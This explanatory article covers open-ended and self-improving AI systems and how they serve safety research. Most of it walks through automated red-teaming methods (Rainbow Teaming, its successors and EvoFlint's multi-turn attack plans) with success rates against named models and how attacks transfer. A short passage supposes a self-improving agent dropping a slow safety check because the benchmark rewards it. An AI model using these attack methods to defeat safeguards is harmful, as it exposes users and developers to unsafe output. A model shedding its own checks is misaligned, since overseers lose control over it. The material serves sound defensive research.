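# Using open-ended and self-improving AI systems to make AI safer

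## What open-ended and self-improving systems are, and how they could serve safety

An open-ended system keeps producing new and varied results instead of working towards a single fixed goal. The usual example is biological evolution, and another is human technology. A self-improving system changes its own code, memory, tools or weights, or builds its successor, and keeps the changes that score better. Computer scientists have studied both for decades, mostly in games, simulated robots and mathematical theory. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks (such as large language models), widened the field considerably because they can propose sensible variations on text or code and roughly judge the results. Some researchers now want to use both kinds of system to make AI safer by finding the ways AI models fail and helping to fix them.

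### Open-endedness

Researchers long used the term "open-ended" loosely. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines it formally, relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as game strategies, aircraft designs or proofs. As they arrive, the observer keeps updating a statistical model that predicts later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

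Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). An observer who stopped learning at t would always have a harder artifact ahead.
- Learnability: for any T, and any t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the history makes the same artifact easier to predict.

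Neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone to make a system open-ended. A television showing random noise is learnable, because the observer gradually works out the distribution of the dots, but after that it shows nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each switch brings novelty, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the observer learns nothing.

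The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could not learn from them, an aerospace student would find them novel and learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would find nothing new. The observer decides what counts as interesting by choosing which errors to measure. For safety, the observers who matter are people, and a system stops being open-ended for them once its output becomes too complicated for them to follow.

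A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is open-ended by this definition because its successive strategies surprised professional players, who could still improve by studying them. AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, also qualifies, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended.

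Most search algorithms, by contrast, use a measure of quality that the user writes down, and alter good solutions to find ones that score higher. This fails when the way to the best solution leads through worse ones. Suppose a simulated robot in a maze is scored by how close it is to the exit. It will enter the dead end nearest the exit and stay there, because every way out first lowers its score. Researchers call such a position a local optimum.

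One remedy, novelty search, drops the goal and rewards only behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. It can solve mazes that a search aimed at the exit cannot. But *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) observes that in a large space, novelty search can keep producing new outcomes forever, few of them relevant to the task. Quality-diversity search compromises by looking for a varied collection of results, each good of its kind.

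### MAP-Elites, step by step

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives a full description of MAP-Elites, the basic quality-diversity algorithm. The user chooses a score and a few dimensions along which the results should vary. For robot designs, the score might be speed, and the dimensions height and weight. Dividing each dimension into bands gives a grid, and the algorithm looks for the best result in every cell, such as the fastest robot that is tall and light or the fastest that is tall and heavy. The grid and its contents form the archive, from which the algorithm builds new results.

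1. Generate some random solutions, measure the features and score of each, and put each in the cell where it belongs. If two land in one cell, keep the better.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random. Its occupant becomes the parent.
3. Copy the parent and change the copy at random, or combine two parents.
4. Measure the features and the score of the new solution.
5. Place it in the cell that its features indicate if that cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 2.

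Step 5 is the most important. A new solution competes only with the occupant of its own cell, which may be different from its parent's cell.

For example, suppose a tester wants questions that a language model gets wrong. The grid has two subjects (arithmetic and history) and two lengths (short and long), and each question's score is the number of times the model answers it wrong in ten attempts. The search starts with a short sum that scores 3 and a short history question that scores 4.

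In round 1 the algorithm picks the short sum and expands it into a paragraph about a shopping trip. The model gets only 2 out of 10 wrong, so the new question scores 2, lower than the short sum, but the algorithm keeps it because the cell for long arithmetic is empty. In round 2 the algorithm picks the shopping question and changes its prices into the dates of a king's reign, producing a long history question that scores 7. In round 3 it cuts that question to one sentence. The shortened question scores 6 and replaces the short history question that had scored 4.

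| | Short arithmetic | Long arithmetic | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | empty | 4 | empty |
| After round 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | empty |
| After round 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The shopping trip was a stepping stone: not much good as a test question, but the way to a better one. A search that kept only its single best question would have thrown it out in round 1. (Chance picks the parents in a real run, and most changes lead nowhere, so real searches need many more rounds than three.)

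Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than a separate search for each cell did. The proposed explanation is "goal switching", where a solution for one cell is a good starting point for another. Mouret and Clune's own paper was a preliminary draft, and they warned that its data might change.

Two limits of the method matter for safety testing. First, an empty cell may mean that no solution of that kind exists or that the search failed to find one, so a tester who sees no failures in a cell cannot conclude that the model is safe there. Second, the user chooses the dimensions, so a kind of failure that corresponds to none of them has no cell of its own. The grid also has a fixed number of cells, so there is less and less new to find once good results fill them. By the definition of Hughes and colleagues, a search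 over a fixed grid is probably only finitely open-ended, although its users generally call it open-ended without qualification.

### Self-improvement and the Gödel machine

In MAP-Elites, the results change but the algorithm stays the same, whereas a self-improving system changes itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern AI agent as the weights of a foundation model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent improves itself when it uses a signal from its own run, such as a failed test, a critique or a proposed edit, to make a lasting change to either part. Changes to the scaffold are usually quick and easy to undo, while changes to the weights are slower and more expensive, and affect the model's behaviour more broadly.

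Lasting improvement carries over into later episodes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this persistent adaptation and distinguishes it from local improvement, which disappears when an episode ends. A chatbot that corrects itself halfway through a conversation has improved only locally. If an agent writes a lesson to a file and loads that file next week, the adaptation is persistent.

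Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea, in which each gain also makes the system better at producing further gains. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer machines, leading to runaway growth. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the later formulation, which requires growth in the system's capacity to improve, not just in its performance on tasks. Under the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a change that the system keeps must alter how it produces the next improvement. An agent that rewrites the code it uses to edit code passes this test, but one that saves better and better notes under a fixed rule does not.

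A self-improving system may pass a revised improvement procedure to its next version without improvement speeding up, because that version may still produce no better successors. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore adopts Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural recursion, where the revised procedure governs a later round, and effective recursion, where independent assessment shows that the revised procedure yields better successors for a comparable budget. Much of the excitement about self-improving agents rests on evidence of structural recursion.

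The loop can also extend beyond one program to a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback between AI progress and AI research at that scale. In its models, acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity feeding it rises by one per cent. The paper's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

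*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest version of self-improvement, a theoretical machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

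The proof searcher tries out candidate rewrites together with candidate proofs. It carries out a rewrite when it has proved that switching to the new code now gives higher expected utility than leaving the old code in place. The old code would keep searching, so the rewrite has to beat anything the old code could be expected to find later. Schmidhuber can therefore claim that each such change is globally optimal and not just a local improvement. The claim is relative to the axioms and the utility function, and it is limited to what can be proved.

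The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher and even the utility function, but a new utility function must be provably better as measured by the old one. This is an attractive property for safety. The machine could not drift away from its original goal by accident, provided that the axioms were true. (If the original goal was a bad one, the proofs would protect that too.)

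Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the obstacles are severe. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Those may include statements that a particular rewrite is useful, and the machine could not make such a rewrite even with unlimited computing power. A real machine also has limited time and memory, so it would miss any improvement whose proof is too long to find.

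For systems built on foundation models, the difficulty is more basic, because no one has axioms from which to prove that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. Even a tool that seems obviously useful, such as one for running tests, can help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the underlying model learned. The paper's own system, a coding agent that edits its own code, replaces the proof with a trial on a programming benchmark. Such a trial is feasible, but it gives evidence only about the benchmark's tasks and doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement.

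### Open-ended search without self-modification, and the reverse

Open-endedness and self-improvement are separate properties, though recent systems often combine them. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a quality-diversity search to find prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. The archive of prompts grows, but none of the models involved change. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their agent without its archive, so that it always modified its latest working version. That system changes itself but explores only one path. A foundation model trained once on a fixed dataset has neither property, since an observer who has modelled the data will eventually find nothing new in the output.

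| | Leaves itself unchanged | Changes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Not open-ended | A foundation model trained once on fixed data | The agent of Zhang and colleagues without its archive |
| Open-ended | Rainbow Teaming | The Darwin Gödel Machine with its archive |

The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Developers retrain foundation models on fresh data, including some from the models' own conversations, so the data is not entirely fixed, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaGo changes its own weights by playing against itself, but its training rule stays the same, so its self-improvement is not recursive. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine can modify only part of itself, because the agent cannot change the underlying foundation model or the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

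Distinguishing open-endedness from self-modification helps to locate the danger in a given system. An open-ended search can produce something nobody anticipated without making any model in it more or less safe. When a system modifies itself, a later version can lack a safeguard that an earlier one had, even if the goal of the search never changes.

### Three proposed uses

The most direct use in safety is finding failures. Red teaming means probing a system for inputs that make it fail, so that its developers can fix the failures. Quality-diversity search suits this because it returns many different failures sorted by kind, whereas a search for the single worst input leaves developers knowing little about the others. It should also work well here because, as Samvelyan and colleagues argue, a prompt that succeeds in one category of harm may need only small changes to succeed in another. That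 makes the first prompt a stepping stone in the same sense as in the worked example.

The same searches can generate tests and training data. Developers can train the target model (the model under test) on safe responses to the inputs in an archive of failures, keeping some inputs back to check whether the repair works on unseen cases. A foundation model can also invent new tasks for another model and so reveal abilities that no human tester thought to look for. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, counts this kind of discovery and repair among his reasons for working in the field. Scoring is the weak point, because a judge model usually has to classify thousands of responses as safe or unsafe, and its verdicts are a proxy objective, a measurable score standing in for what the designers want. A search that is good at finding the target model's mistakes may also find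 many responses that the judge wrongly marks as unsafe, which then go into the training data labelled as failures.

The most ambitious proposal is to have a system improve its own safety. A self-improving agent keeps whatever changes its evaluation rewards, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that an evaluation that includes safety or transparency could lead the agent to build better safeguards into itself. They made a preliminary attempt to use this approach against hallucination (false statements presented as fact). They also warn that if the benchmark leaves out a property people care about, the loop could amplify the resulting fault over successive generations. For instance, if the score counts only solved programming tasks and a slow safety check makes the agent fail a few, selection will favour versions that drop the check.

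## Rainbow Teaming, a search for many different failures

By 2024 the usual way to automate red teaming was to have one language model write attacks on another. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the more often such attacks succeed, the more they resemble one another. Other methods rely on people for variety. In PAIR, for instance, an attacking model revises its prompt after each refusal, but someone first has to specify the harmful behaviour to aim for, so the human work grows with the number of different attacks wanted. Rainbow Teaming used quality-diversity search to try to find attacks that were both varied and successful.

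The method descends from MADRID, which Samvelyan (2024) describes in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. MADRID looks for errors in TiZero, an agent trained to play a football video game. MADRID's archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, with a further dimension for a set of reference policies (other ways of playing, used for comparison). In each round, it alters a stored game situation and estimates the regret, which is roughly how much better the reference policy would do from there than TiZero. Situations with higher regret replace those with lower regret. Regret is a more sensible score than goals conceded, because a position that no player could rescue has no regret and drops out. One weakness MADRID found concerned offsides.

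### How the search works

Rainbow Teaming applies the same idea to prompts. One axis of its grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and the other has ten attack styles, which are ways of framing or disguising a request, such as slang or role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. Besides the target model, the search needs a mutator, which rewrites prompts, and a judge model. Samvelyan and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters for both. After filling the archive with some first attempts, the search repeats five steps:

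1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and separately pick the cell for which to write a new one.
2. Have the mutator rewrite the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. Discard the result if it is too similar to the prompt it came from.
4. Send it to the target model and collect the response.
5. Have the judge model compare this response with the one that the cell's present prompt drew. The prompt behind the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

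Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it writes the prompt. It therefore needs no classifier to sort prompts, and the mutator can't skip whole categories that are hard for it to write. The search can also make more attempts at cells where the current prompt is weak. However, the loop doesn't check whether a prompt meant as role play actually is role play.

In step 5, the judge model compares two responses, without seeing the prompts, and picks the worse one. It votes several times with the order swapped because language models tend to favour one position. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparison to grading for two reasons. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A fixed scale also has a maximum score, and once prompts reach it, the search can't tell which of them is better.

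The researchers tested this by replacing the judge model with the score from Llama Guard, a classifier trained to flag unsafe text. Success rose as measured by Llama Guard but fell as measured by GPT-4, and the prompts looked worse to them. The archive almost stopped changing once the scores approached their maximum. This is an example of objective hacking, which means raising a measurable score without achieving what the score stands for. Comparison has no maximum score, but the judge model's preferences are still only a proxy for human ones.

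The similarity filter in step 3 threw away about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the share of successful prompts in the archive rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive became much more repetitive. Because the risk categories overlap, one very effective prompt could spread into many cells almost unchanged. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the prompts in an archive share the same word sequences, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The unfiltered archive also compressed to about a sixth of its file size, compared with about a third for the filtered one. Near-copies do show that a single weakness in the model spans several categories, but a developer needs to find that weakness only once.

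### Results on the first target models

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search for 2,000 rounds against several small open models and used GPT-4 to classify the responses. About 92% of the prompts in the final archives succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.5. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were no more resistant than the 7-billion-parameter version, with at least 90% of prompts succeeding against them.

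The 92% success rate means that the search ended with a working attack in roughly 92 of the archive's 100 cells. The archive contains only the winners of thousands of comparisons, so the figure doesn't measure how often a typical attack succeeds. The rate also depends on how the developer sets up the model. When Llama 2-chat 7B ran with an old standing instruction that stressed safety, the rate fell to 51% as judged by GPT-4 and 74% as judged by Llama Guard. The developer had already dropped that instruction because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

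Two ablations (runs with one part of the method removed) tested whether stepping stones matter. In one, the search wrote every prompt from scratch, without using the archive. In the other, it kept the archive but rewrote each prompt only for the cell it was already in. The full method beat both against Llama 2-chat 7B, so reusing old prompts and moving them between cells both appear to help.

A version of the search that looks for trivia questions gave similar results. It sorts questions by topic, length and question word, and counts a question as a success when a larger model answers it better than the target model does. It keeps failed questions in otherwise empty cells, but only as material for later rewrites. It filled 97% of its grid with an average score of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 for a search that wrote every question from scratch.

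Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their method with PAIR on 100 specific harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. With the same model writing the attacks, PAIR produced 2,000 prompts and Rainbow Teaming 1,000. Llama Guard classified 66 of the Rainbow Teaming prompts as successful, covering 41 behaviours, and 14 of the PAIR prompts, covering 11. JailbreakBench's own classifier counted 8 successes for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for PAIR. Rainbow Teaming had more successes under both classifiers, but Llama Guard counted about eight times as many as JailbreakBench's classifier did in the same set of Rainbow Teaming prompts. Anyone quoting a success rate from this literature should therefore name the classifier.

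The last of these experiments tested prompts found against one model on other models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded, meaning that Llama Guard classified at least one of four responses as unsafe.

| Prompts found against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
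| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

On average, a prompt was about half as successful on a new model as on the one it was found against. Prompts that defeat a well-defended model usually work on a weaker one, but the reverse is much rarer. A developer therefore can't test a robust model with an archive built against a fragile one. Llama 2, for example, would have looked almost perfectly safe if tested with Mistral's archive. More worryingly, two thirds of the prompts found against a free 8-billion-parameter model also worked on GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the time, even though the search had never used that model.

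### Repairing the model and attacking it again

For the repair experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They kept three archives (300 prompts) for testing and used the other twelve (1,200 prompts) for training. They used the larger Llama 2-chat 70B, with a specially written instruction, to generate a safe refusal for each training prompt, then fine-tuned the 7B model on the pairs of prompts and refusals.

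Before the repair, 92% of the held-out prompts succeeded when scored with GPT-4 and 95% when scored with Llama Guard. Afterwards, the figures were 0.3% and 0.7%. PAIR's success rate on the JailbreakBench behaviours fell from 14% to zero, which suggests that the repair also helped against attacks not used in the training. Samvelyan and colleagues then ran Rainbow Teaming from scratch against the repaired model. After 2,000 rounds, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

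The rates of 0.3% and 39% differ because the two sets of test prompts were found in different ways. The held-out prompts came from the same search as the training prompts, in which one mutator wrote in ten styles against the unrepaired model. Holding some prompts back helps detect a model that has only memorised individual prompts, but the test still closely resembles the training data. All 300 prompts also date from before the repair, so none is fitted to any weaknesses that remained after it. In the fresh search, a prompt kept its cell only if it drew a worse response from the repaired model than its rivals did, so the archive gradually filled with attacks that the training had missed.

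A defender should plan around the 39%, because an attacker who meets a refusal will usually try something else. The 0.3% is good evidence only that known attacks copied from one user to another have mostly stopped working. A different attacker might exceed 39%, because that figure comes from one search with one budget, using a mutator whose typical attacks the model had just been trained against. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of attack and repair to lower the figure, but they ran only one.

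The repair seemed to do little harm to the model's general performance. Accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on a school mathematics test and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a broad knowledge test, while an automatic helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. None of these tests measures how often the repaired model refuses a harmless request that looks dangerous. Training on 1,200 refusals and nothing else has the obvious risk of making such false refusals more common, and safety measures often have this effect. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that filtering the model's inputs and outputs with a newer Llama Guard cut English-language violations by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals.

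### Limits

Rainbow Teaming searches a fixed grid, so it can miss failures that the grid's categories don't cover, though Samvelyan and colleagues point out that users can add categories or store several prompts per cell. For example, Meta warned that Llama 3 might still produce harmful content, particularly in languages other than English, but the original grid has no axis for language. The closest category is an attack style for uncommon dialects.

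The search also takes a lot of computation. Each round makes two calls to the mutator, one to the target model and four to the judge model, so a run of 2,000 rounds needs 14,000 calls, each of which processes a whole batch of prompts. A run typically took about two days, and the researchers had access to between 128 and 256 high-end graphics processors during the project.

The accuracy of the classifiers that count successes is a more serious worry. They did reasonably well on general safety. Four of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand and judged 70% unsafe, while GPT-4 classified 66% as unsafe and Llama Guard 77%. The classifiers agreed with the human labels almost as often as the humans agreed with one another. Classification went less well on cybersecurity, where the grid combined ten attack tactics with ten prompt lengths and the automatic evaluation marked every prompt in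 every archive as a success.

| Target model | Automatic evaluation | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% |

For the two larger models, then, the experts judged that one in five of the supposed failures was not a failure. Training on such an archive would teach a model to refuse requests it had handled acceptably. The percentages are rough because the experts looked at only one run, but a tester should still be suspicious of a perfect automatic score.

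### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addressed the unchecked styles. It kept a fixed grid, with 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, but used separate judge models to decide which cell each prompt belonged in. Instead of evolving individual prompts, it trained four small attacking models, each responsible for some of the styles. An attacking model's reward is the product of three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that it falls in the requested risk category, and that the prompt has the requested style. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the reward is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, so a model can't earn a high reward by using the same style for every request.

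When Wang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming under this stricter labelling, it covered only 40% of the grid on Llama 3.1 8B, 46% on Qwen2.5 7B and 66% on Gemma 2 9B. Their own method covered 96 to 98%. A full Rainbow Teaming archive may therefore contain fewer kinds of attack than its labels indicate. The comparison between the two methods is not entirely even, because Rainbow Teaming started from raw public test prompts, which covered 11 to 13% of the grid, while the attacking models in their method first trained on prompts that PAIR had already improved. That training alone, when it included the requested category and style, brought coverage to between 75 and 83%.

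A judge model's labels can be wrong too, so Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles. Their method's combined score for quality and coverage dropped by 2% to 10% but stayed above the scores of the other trained attackers. The prompts it found against Gemma 2 9B also transferred to the commercial models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat better than rival methods' prompts did.

Much of the work on successors has been limited to small open models. *RainbowPlus* (2025), for instance, made its direct comparison with Rainbow Teaming on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues at the company Reinforce Labs report results on recent commercial models in *EvoFlint* (2026). They argue that leading models now resist most single-prompt attacks but remain vulnerable over a longer conversation. Their archive therefore stores conversation plans, divided into phases that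 each have an aim and a turn limit. Language models revise and combine these plans, and carry them out against the target model.

EvoFlint is a step towards a search that discovers its own categories. It keeps a fixed list of six risk categories but has no list of styles. Instead, it converts each plan's description into a list of numbers and uses these to measure how much two plans differ in meaning. Each new plan competes with the most similar plans in its risk category, and a plan unlike any already stored has a good chance of being kept. The tenth near-copy of a successful plan will probably be rejected, an effect Rainbow Teaming achieved with its similarity filter. EvoFlint scores plans on the worst response they drew as well as on how often they succeeded, so a plan that nearly worked can survive as a starting point for later plans.

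Qiao and colleagues measured success as the share of 159 harmful behaviours that the archive could elicit from each target model. This differs from the share of an archive's prompts that succeed, so their figures do not show whether models have become safer since 2024. The table compares their results with those of X-Teaming, the strongest earlier method in their tests.

| Target model | EvoFlint | X-Teaming |
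|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% |

These results call for caution because Qiao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge model and did not test how much the ranking depends on it. X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 behaviours on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they stopped the evaluation. They also did not compare EvoFlint with Rainbow Teaming, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from dropping the list of styles and how much from using whole conversations.

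The results by category are probably more useful to a developer than the totals, because a total of 35.8% doesn't show that a model can resist nearly every attack in one area and very few in another. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the search succeeded with 91% of the cybercrime behaviours, but only 9% of those involving other illegal activity and none of the chemical and biological ones. On GPT-5.4, it succeeded with 88% of the behaviours on cybercrime, 85% on misinformation, 47% on chemical and biological topics and 36% on illegal activity. Qiao and colleagues think safety training most likely explains why the search found no chemical or biological failures in Sonnet. The search's limit of five generations of plans may also have contributed, and they say a longer run might still find something.

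Other researchers have moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, which can cause harm through what they do as well as what they write. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a grid much like the original, with eight risk categories and eight attack styles, but it covers harms such as property loss and data leakage. It examines the sequence of steps the agent took. One model analyses why an attack succeeded in one cell and failed in another, then a second model writes the next attempt. *OpenART* (2026) evolves the test environments in which the agents work.

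### Use by developers

All of these methods find failures but don't fix them. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes automated red teaming in general for this, because a person still has to study the findings, design a remedy and release it. The proposed architecture would automate the repair as well.

Meta, where most of the Rainbow Teaming researchers worked, used the method to develop Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists Rainbow Teaming among the techniques that generated data for safety training, and Samvelyan adds that it was also used to evaluate the models. This shows that a large developer found the method practical enough to adopt, but not how much the method contributed, because a finished model's safety results reflect all of its training data. The repair experiment on Llama 2 is better evidence of the effect, since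 nothing else changed between the two measurements.

### The dual-use objection

A program that finds hundreds of ways to make a model misbehave is also useful to people who want that misbehavior. Samvelyan and colleagues reply that their method is a poor choice for such people because it needs far more computing power than simpler attacks, and its undirected search is unlikely to produce a prompt for one particular purpose, such as generating a fake news article about a named politician. They also withheld the instructions they gave to the mutator.

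Later work has weakened both parts of this reply. Wang and colleagues trained their attackers in about 48 hours on two graphics processors, starting from GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, and they published their code. The search can also be directed. Samvelyan and colleagues themselves aimed it at 100 specific behaviours when they compared it with PAIR, and a conversation plan in EvoFlint can serve any goal in its risk category. Because attacks can transfer between models, an attacker can run the search unobserved on a free model and then try the results on a commercial one.

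A better defence of this research is that finding many different failures helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker with a single harmful aim needs only one prompt that works, which simpler methods such as PAIR already look for. A developer has to deal with all the ways in, including those no attacker has tried yet, so an archive that covers a hundred combinations is much more useful to them. But it only helps if the developer acts on what the search finds and then runs the search again. An archive mainly helps attackers if someone publishes it before the failures are fixed, or if it works on other companies' models and their developers never see it.

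## Automated Capability Discovery, in which one model writes tests for another

In Automated Capability Discovery, one foundation model invents tests as it goes along and another takes them, so people don't have to draw up a grid beforehand as they do for Rainbow Teaming. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, compare this to how people test a newly released model, trying their favourite trick questions and then moving on to harder problems. The aim is to find abilities as well as failures.

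### How the loop works

Lu and colleagues call the model that writes the tests the "scientist". The target model, which they call the "subject", can be a different model or the same one. The archive starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting word for word, and each round adds at most one new "task family":

1. Show the scientist part of the archive, with the full code of one earlier family and summaries of others.
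2. Have it write a new family as a short Python program. The program contains two versions of a task, instructions for the target model, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Run the program on the target model and show the scientist the result. The scientist has up to five rounds of revision to fix errors or change the difficulty.
4. Find the five most similar families in the archive and ask GPT-4o whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, discard it.
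5. Test the target model on the surviving tasks with five attempts, and record the family as a capability or a failure. The threshold for success is 60%.

When a task has one correct answer, the scoring function can compute that answer in code. For more open-ended tasks, such as writing a short story, it calls GPT-4o as a judge and gives it criteria, for instance that the story has at least 200 words and a clear ending.

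In step 4, GPT-4o decides whether a task is interesting by considering its subject area, its difficulty, the ability it measures and whether the target model succeeded, without using a formula. Tasks do not compete for cells as they do in MAP-Elites, so nothing in the archive is replaced. There is also no score to maximise. The scientist is instructed to write tasks that could reveal surprising abilities or failures, but an easy task also enters the archive if it adds something new. The share of failed tasks in the archive is therefore not comparable to an attack success rate.

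### The study of GPT-4o

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model of 2024, was both scientist and target. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new task families, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups, from Sudoku and debugging to contract law and poetry. The run cost $450. Lu and colleagues put this at about $0.10 per task, but their figure includes rejected proposals. Each task family that was kept cost about $0.34. Both figures are far lower than the cost of paying people to write tests.

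GPT-4o also wrote a report on the results. It succeeded on 87.6% of all tasks according to the automatic scores, with 98% on scientific reasoning and 56% on advanced mathematics. Lu and colleagues chose the most striking examples by hand because the automatic selection was not as good. They recommend that the method add to existing safety tests rather than replace them.

One of the surprising successes was a new 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The researchers could not find this version online, so GPT-4o probably had not memorised the answer. One of the surprising failures was on a task that looks far easier. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two steps but did not replace "dog".

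That answer is not clearly a failure, however. By the third step the word is "Dog" with a capital letter, so a program that followed the three steps literally, using a case-sensitive search for "dog", would not find it and would give the same answer as GPT-4o. Most people would still have written "Cat", but a developer who trained the model to do so would be addressing an ambiguity in the question.

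Lu and colleagues checked for such problems by surveying human raters, who considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The raters also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were right, and the automatic scores agreed with them at an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 combines two rates: the share of automatically accepted answers that the raters also judged correct, and the share of answers the raters judged correct that the automatic scoring accepted. Agreement was good on tasks that the raters found easy or moderately hard, and lower on those they found very difficult.

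The F1 score of 0.86 is hard to interpret when most answers are correct. If people thought 75% of the answers were right, a judge that accepted every answer would also score about 0.86, and GPT-4o's measured success rate over the whole archive was higher than 75%. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the automated scoring catches wrong answers. Lu and colleagues found that the scoring erred slightly towards passing answers that people had marked wrong, which is the worse kind of error for a safety test because it hides failures.

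### Changing the target model and the scientist

To compare models, the researchers gave the same 1,330 families to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model. It did far worse than GPT-4o on multi-step reasoning and structured work, but the gap was narrower in creative writing. GPT-4o could do almost everything Llama could. An archive can thus serve as an ordinary benchmark for later models.

But the scientist had adjusted those tasks to GPT-4o, and many were too hard for the smaller model. When Lu and colleagues ran a fresh search against Llama 3 8B, the scientist adapted to it and found 1,395 new families, with failures that reveal more about the model's particular weaknesses. Llama could not rotate a 3-by-3 grid, and on one logic puzzle it repeated the same deduction until it ran out of space. GPT-4o could not have learned about these failures from its training data, which ended before that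 version of Llama came out.

They then used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the target. Claude produced 2,873 new task families, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had, in 46 clusters and at about one and a half times the cost. It covered most of the same areas and added stranger tasks, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. When asked for a cipher made of colour words, GPT-4o used animal names instead, a failure that is hard to attribute to a flaw in the question.

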